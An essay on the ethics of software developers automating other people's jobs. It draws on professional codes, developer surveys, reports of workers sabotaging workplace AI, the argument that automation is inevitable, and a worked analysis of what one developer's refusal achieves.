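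Joseph Weizenbaum designed an early computerised banking system before he joined MIT and wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist (ben-Aaron, 1985, *Weizenbaum examines computers and society*). In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he mocked the standard essay on the subject, which praises computers, mentions threats to privacy and jobs, and then returns to praise. He thought his colleagues treated the harms as a formality. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he called the myth of technological inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". In the 1985 interview, he argued that banks without computers might have had to decentralise to handle the growing number of cheques, so his own system had helped them avoid changing.

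### What the professional codes ask

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional society, revised its code of ethics in 2018. *ACM’s Code of Ethics Offers Updated Guidelines for Computing Professionals* quotes the code's principles that the public good is always the primary consideration and that all people are stakeholders in computing. Those stakeholders must include people whose work a program takes over.

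The ACM's ethics code (2018) tells members to avoid harm, defined as negative consequences, especially significant and unjust ones. Members who cause harm unintentionally should undo or reduce it as far as possible. When the interests of different groups conflict, the code says the less advantaged should get more attention. According to Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), the code also urges companies not to market some products if they can't reduce the ill effects.

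The ACM code of ethics doesn't mention people who lose their jobs to automation. Its examples of harm include injury, leaked information and damage to property, reputation or the environment. A year without pay is certainly a significant negative consequence, but people disagree about whether it is unjust. The code also asks managers to improve the working lives of their staff, which helps a software company's own employees but not the clerks at its customers' offices. The engineering society IEEE's code, which tells members to put public safety, health and welfare first, is no more specific about lost jobs.

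Neither code has much force. Doctors can lose their licences for breaking their profession's rules, but programmers don't need a licence, and most never join ACM.

### Developers' views in 2025 and 2026

Stack Overflow, which sells its data to AI companies, runs one of the largest surveys of developers. Its *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) drew about 49,000 responses, and 64% of those who answered a question about whether AI threatened their job said it did not, down from 68% a year earlier. For *State of Devs 2026* (2026), Devographics, which surveys web developers every year, asked 5,463 people between July and September 2026 whether they would have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control. About 26% thought this likely and 50% unlikely.

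Woollacott's *Organizations need to help developers grow alongside the technology* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,000 developers in the United States and four European countries by the software and consulting company Adaptavist. Nearly half thought AI was making software development a less attractive career, and three in ten said it was already harming their own progress. They complained of having fewer chances to learn by doing and of spending time checking AI's output. The World Economic Forum's *Software developers are the vanguard of how AI is redefining work* (2026) reports that four in ten developers said in 2025 that AI had widened their career opportunities. The Forum's members are large companies, many of which are adopting AI.

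These results may describe different groups of people. In *How tech workers are feeling in 2026*, published by a newsletter for technology workers, Segal and Rachitsky (2026) found that about half felt more capable and confident because of AI, while the other half felt less sure of their value.

Developers have become slightly more enthusiastic about AI tools. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses, and 14,428 of them included an answer to the question below.

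| View of using AI tools at work | Stack Overflow, 2025 | Stack Overflow, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very favourable | 23% | 32% |
| Somewhat favourable | 37% | 30% |
| Neutral or unsure | 20% | 17% |
| Somewhat unfavourable | 11% | 15% |
| Very unfavourable | 10% | 7% |

In the same 2026 survey, 33% of 18,876 respondents said they were unhappy at work and 22% said they were happy, a worse balance than the year before. Developers like their jobs less even though they like the tools more, which is possible because a person can enjoy working with an agent and still worry about what her employer will do with the time it saves.

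Devographics reports that about two-thirds of respondents had recently felt less motivated, but this is a share of the people who ticked at least one symptom on a list that had no option for having none (2,943 of 4,484). Among everyone who took the survey, the share was 54%. The share who had ever had burnout was 62%, the same as in the previous year. All these surveys also rely on volunteers, and they miss many of the people AI may have hurt most, because someone who left the profession or never got into it is unlikely to take a developer survey.

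Pride in the craft shows up more in essays than in surveys. In *Our Servants Will Do That For Us*, Borretti expects software engineering to disappear as a profession if AI models overcome their current limitations, such as the lack of long-term memory. His impression as one engineer is that most mathematicians hate what AI is doing to the intellectual side of their field, while many software engineers don't care.

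### How many workers sabotage AI?

In a survey by Writer (2026), a company that sells AI agents to businesses, 29% of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI. Headlines that year reported this as nearly a third of workers. The survey ran between December 2025 and January 2026 and covered 1,200 executives and 1,200 employees in the United States and Europe. The employees were office workers of all kinds, and all of them used generative AI at work.

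Writer's examples of sabotage include entering company information into public AI tools, using unapproved tools and refusing to use AI. An employee who pastes a report into a chatbot because the company's own tool is poor is breaking the rules, but she isn't resisting AI. Fortune (2026) emphasised a more dramatic form, tampering with performance reviews to make AI look less effective. In an earlier Writer survey, 31% of employees reported some form of sabotage, but Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that only about one in ten had lowered the quality of their work, tampered with metrics or refused AI altogether.

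Passive resistance may be more common. Software Finder, a site that helps companies choose software, surveyed 1,005 American workers in June 2026. Half said they were actively resisting new AI tools, and 45% gave fear of becoming replaceable as their reason (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*).

Neither survey covers developers in particular. Developers seem to be refusing AI agents less and less. In 2025, 38% of Stack Overflow's respondents had no plans to use them. A year later, 66% of those who used AI worked with coding agents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026).

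### The tool does more good than harm

A developer can defend a tool by adding up its effects. This defense depends on a factual claim, that the gains exceed the losses, and a moral claim, that it is right to build any tool that meets this condition. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, make a strong version of this argument. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they expect full automation to bring great abundance and medical cures that lengthen billions of lives, so they want it sooner.

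No single developer can properly check whether automating a job is a net benefit, because that depends on prices and on what displaced people do next. But developers often have some evidence of how many people their software will displace. A scheduling program for a hospital that can't find enough clerks will probably displace few people, while one marketed as cutting staff by 40% will probably displace many, if it works.

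The moral premise faces the usual objection to the Kaldor–Hicks test, that a net gain does not in itself help the people who lose. Defenders can reply that a rule against harming anybody would have ruled out the power loom and the computer. This is a reason not to ban the tool, but it doesn't address the view that its makers should build it and also help the people who lose by it.

### Someone else would build it anyway

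Wiener saw this problem in 1949, and the founders of Mechanize have turned it into a full argument:

1. A technology appears soon after its prerequisites do, whoever is working on it.
2. Attempts to stop a technology fail if it gives large advantages and has no good substitute.
3. AI that replaces workers has such an advantage over AI that assists them, because an assistant always needs a person present. A cleaner with a better vacuum can clean one room at a time, but a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms.
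4. Developers can therefore only choose whether to bring full automation about sooner or wait for others to do it.

The evidence for the first step is a list of simultaneous inventions. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminium in 1886, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day in 1876.

Drago replies in *Technocalvinism* with examples of inventions that people could have used but did not. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. The ancient Greeks built a mechanical computer for astronomy, and nobody made anything as complex for over a thousand years. Drago also argues that people can steer technology, as governments did by subsidising renewable energy long before it could compete with coal. He co-founded Workshop Labs and wants talented people to build AI that keeps workers competitive, so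 he is recruiting for his side of the dispute, as his opponents are for theirs.

A modern business tool is more like the telephone than the Aztec wheel, because many companies watch the same market and can hire people with the same skills. Mechanize is therefore probably right that someone else would build most such tools. But when they get built is less fixed than the examples suggest. The first British and German jet engines ran within a month of each other in 1937, yet a German jet aircraft flew in 1939 and a British one in 1941. Barnett and colleagues themselves accept that resistance can cause delay.

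Drago objects that people who really thought their cause inevitable wouldn't need to recruit for it, and the Mechanize essay ends with a job advertisement for software engineers. Mechanize could consistently answer that there is an advantage in being first, but that would make it responsible for hastening automation.

The argument also depends on the moral premise, which its defenders seldom state, that nobody is to blame for a harm that would have happened anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams (1973) tested this idea with the case of George, an unemployed chemist who can take a job researching chemical weapons. If he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept leaves out something important, because it treats his deepest commitments as one more item to add up. Someone can agree with Williams and still admit that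 George's refusal would not help the weapons' victims.

### What a three-month delay is worth

Suppose the developer asked to write the program that would replace the ten specialists refuses, and the company needs three months to find someone else. The specialists keep their jobs that much longer. They still go a year without work afterwards, and those who find new jobs still earn $20,000 less from then on.

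| Specialist | Career loss if the program arrives now | Loss if it arrives three months later | Gain from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30, finds a $60,000 job | $760,000 | $755,000 | $5,000 |
| Aged 60, finds a $60,000 job | $160,000 | $155,000 | $5,000 |
| Aged 60, nobody hires her | $400,000 | $380,000 | $20,000 |

If all ten workers find new jobs, the developer's refusal gains them a total of $50,000. The firm and its customers lose three months of savings, or $175,000. By accepting, the developer therefore causes $50,000 of harm and $175,000 of benefit, rather than the millions that the program eventually moves around.

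If someone else would have built the tool anyway, a developer does less harm by building it, but also less good. She can't use this to excuse the displacement and still take credit for all the savings. Her refusal would have only a small effect, harmful if the program is good for society and beneficial if it is bad. Whether this program is good depends on who gets the savings, because $50,000 could easily matter more to the specialists than $175,000 would to a very rich owner.

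Refusing to write a program that automates specialists' work can also cost a developer more than it gives the specialists. If she earns $148,100, the average salary for American developers, and spends six months looking for another job, she loses about $74,000. She could help the specialists just as much financially by writing the program and giving them $50,000 of her pay. Hardly anyone would do this, though, and it would not save the specialists' jobs or their standing at work.

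### When many people refuse

Suppose only 40 engineers in the world can build a certain tool, and the project needs five of them. If 35 refuse, the remaining five still deliver it on time. If one more refuses, the project stops until somebody trains another engineer, which might take two years.

If 40 engineers have the skill to build a tool, and enough refusals would stop the project and delay the tool by 24 months, the effect of one engineer's refusal depends on what the others do. If she expects nobody else to refuse, she can expect her refusal to have no effect. If she has no idea how many of the other 39 will refuse, there is about a 1 in 40 chance that her refusal is the one that stops the project, so it delays the tool by 18 days on average. If she learns from a public pledge that between 33 and 37 others will refuse, her chance rises to 1 in 5 and the average delay to nearly five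 months. Refusal therefore works best when few people have the skill and they know each other's plans.

Drago thinks AI researchers are in this position. He points out that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars and reportedly had to add $500 million when the researcher said no. Ordinary developers have far less power, since American companies now hire fewer than half as many of them as in 2022. Coding agents reduce that power further. If agents cut the team in the example from five people to two, 39 of the 40 engineers would have to refuse.

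Even when employees succeed in refusing a project, the work may just go to another company. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse, and the Pentagon gave the work to other companies.

### The employer or the state is responsible

Milton Friedman (1970) argued that a manager who spends the owners' money on social causes is in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax, which elected governments should do. The same reasoning applies to a developer who drags out a project to protect the jobs of a customer's clerks. The customer decides whether to dismiss them, and the state decides what benefits and training they get. On this view, responsibility belongs to those who make the decisions and can pay for the consequences, and a developer usually can't do either.

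The main objection to a developer leaving the problem of displaced workers to others is that she can't rely on them to do what she knows they don't do. Even an uncapped version of American wage insurance would replace less than a fifth of a typical displaced developer's loss.

Friedman's supporters can fairly reply that nobody elected the developer, and that she may favour the clerks she has met over thousands of customers she hasn't. That is a reason for her not to decide the matter alone, but it doesn't justify ignoring it. Wiener did something like this when he took the question to the union instead of settling it himself. Several people can be responsible for the same harm in different ways. The employer may owe severance pay, while the developer owes an honest account of what the tool will do and, as a voter, can support better benefits.

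### Builders have special duties

Wiener told Reuther that he did not want to be personally responsible for mass unemployment. His position rests on the idea that a builder who foresees the harm, helps cause it and earns money from it owes the victims more than a bystander does. Similarly, under the ACM code, those who cause unintended harm should reduce it.

The main objection comes from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that people who win a competitive examination or succeed in an overcrowded profession benefit from others' loss, but that the losers have no right to protection from it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. If a new restaurant owes nothing to the old one across the street, it isn't obvious why a programmer should owe something to a clerk whose job the programmer automates.

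One reply is that a restaurant owner who loses to a competitor can still cook for a living, whereas a program that does a clerk's work lowers the value of her skill to every employer that can buy the program. This makes the harm larger but doesn't prove it is a different kind of harm, and a supermarket chain can also ruin shopkeepers across a country.

Even so, a weaker version of the idea of special duties still holds. A developer who maintains a general database program can't foresee whom it will displace, but one who spends a month watching three clerks to automate their work knows them by name and can help them a good deal without much sacrifice.

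### Automating a colleague's job

Suppose a company asks a developer to automate the invoice checks that three colleagues do for $50,000 a year each. She has to sit with them to learn which suppliers send odd invoices, so they are helping to replace themselves. A contractor would build the program if she refused, but she would still be responsible for deceiving her colleagues if she let them think it would only make their work easier.

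Before she starts, she can ask her manager what will happen to the three employees. If the program costs $20,000 a year, the company saves $130,000 a year. Keeping all three on full pay for three months while they look for other work, inside the company or outside, would cost $37,500, or about three and a half months of savings. A manager may well agree to that if someone raises it early, but is less likely to once the savings are in the budget.

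### Automating one's own job in secret

In 2017 a programmer wrote on The Workplace, a Stack Exchange site about office life, that he had automated his job, which was close to data entry on an old system. The Loop's *Is it unethical for me to not tell my employer I’ve automated* (2017) quotes him as saying that a month of his predecessor's work now took about ten minutes. He had kept this quiet for six months on full-time pay and had put in a few mistakes so that the results would look like a person's work. Quartz's *Is it unethical for me to not tell my employer I’ve automated* reports thousands of comments on other sites.

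A programmer who had automated his job without telling his employer was afraid that the employer would take the program and dismiss him. In Big Think's *Is it ethical to get paid for 40 hours a week*, the technology writer John C. Havens says the programmer did nothing unethical and notes that employers seldom agonise like this over their own decisions. Others thought the programmer owed his employer the truth. Another programmer, quoted by Business Insider, had automated a similar job and told his employer, who moved him to work that suited him better. He said this later saved him from layoffs.

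Much depends on what the company is paying for. A contractor who charges a fixed price for each month's data can finish in ten minutes and keep the gain. An employee who reports 40 hours and works two is lying about something his employer cares about. The planted mistakes are hard to defend in either case because other people spent time finding them.

His fear was reasonable. The Hustle's *What happens when you automate your own job?* reports that The Atlantic spoke to a dozen people who said they had automated their own jobs, and nearly all were afraid to tell their employers. The secrecy also hurts companies, which could use the programs elsewhere. A company could promise a year's salary to anyone who automates their job away. It would break even after one year and keep the whole saving after that.

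### Training a replacement

Employers have long asked departing staff to train the people who will take over from them. In 2015, The New York Times reported that Disney was laying off about 250 technology workers and that some had to train their replacements from an outsourcing company. A developer who corrects a coding agent's work, or writes down how she solves problems so that an AI system can learn from it, is in a similar position. The resulting AI can also replace people at other companies who had no say.

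A worker who refuses alone achieves little if a colleague will do the training instead. But workers who know something that nobody has written down can ask for something in return, such as longer severance pay or a transfer. They have to ask before they hand the knowledge over, because afterwards they have nothing left to bargain with.

### Tools that assist and tools that replace

Mechanize calls the choice between assisting and replacing workers a false one. Drago thinks the choice is real for now, because people who want to stay employed will pay for tools that keep them useful. He worries that this market will shrink once many of them lose their incomes, so he wants developers to build such tools soon.

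A tool that only assists developers can still shrink a team, so its label doesn't settle its effect. Developers can learn more by asking whether it takes over the expert part of the job, which tends to lower pay, according to Autor and Thompson's evidence. A program for junior developers could write the code for them, or it could let them write it and explain their mistakes. The program that writes the code would probably sell better, so a company that chose to explain mistakes instead would be giving up income for the sake of its users' skills.

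### What an engineer can do

Design choices require the least sacrifice from software professionals. A team can keep people in charge of decisions that require judgement, or make a tool easy to check so that less experienced staff can use it. It can also plan a gradual launch, which gives affected workers time to look for other jobs. An engineer who knows a launch date can press her employer or client to announce it early. The announcement matters more than the delay, since three extra months do little for a clerk who doesn't know her job is ending.

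Objecting openly is riskier. In Writer's survey, 60% of executives planned to lay off employees who can't or won't use AI. Sabotage is riskier still, and it gives the employer false information about the tool, which can also harm customers and colleagues.

Workers acting together can get protections that individuals can't. After a 148-day strike in 2023, American screenwriters won a contract under which studios can't require them to use AI. In Germany, employers must tell elected works councils about plans to introduce AI, and the councils can bring in an expert at the employer's expense. Few American software developers belong to a union, and those with secure jobs may bargain mainly for themselves. A contract that only forbids layoffs wouldn't help juniors whom the company no longer hires, so a union that wanted to help them would also have to bargain for trainee posts.

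The share of Stack Overflow survey respondents in one-person businesses rose from about 4% to about 10% in 2026, though the figures don't show how many left a job by choice. A developer who leaves a company that can easily replace her changes little about what it builds. She has a much larger effect if she leaves to write scheduling software for clinics too small to interest any vendor, because nobody else would have written it.
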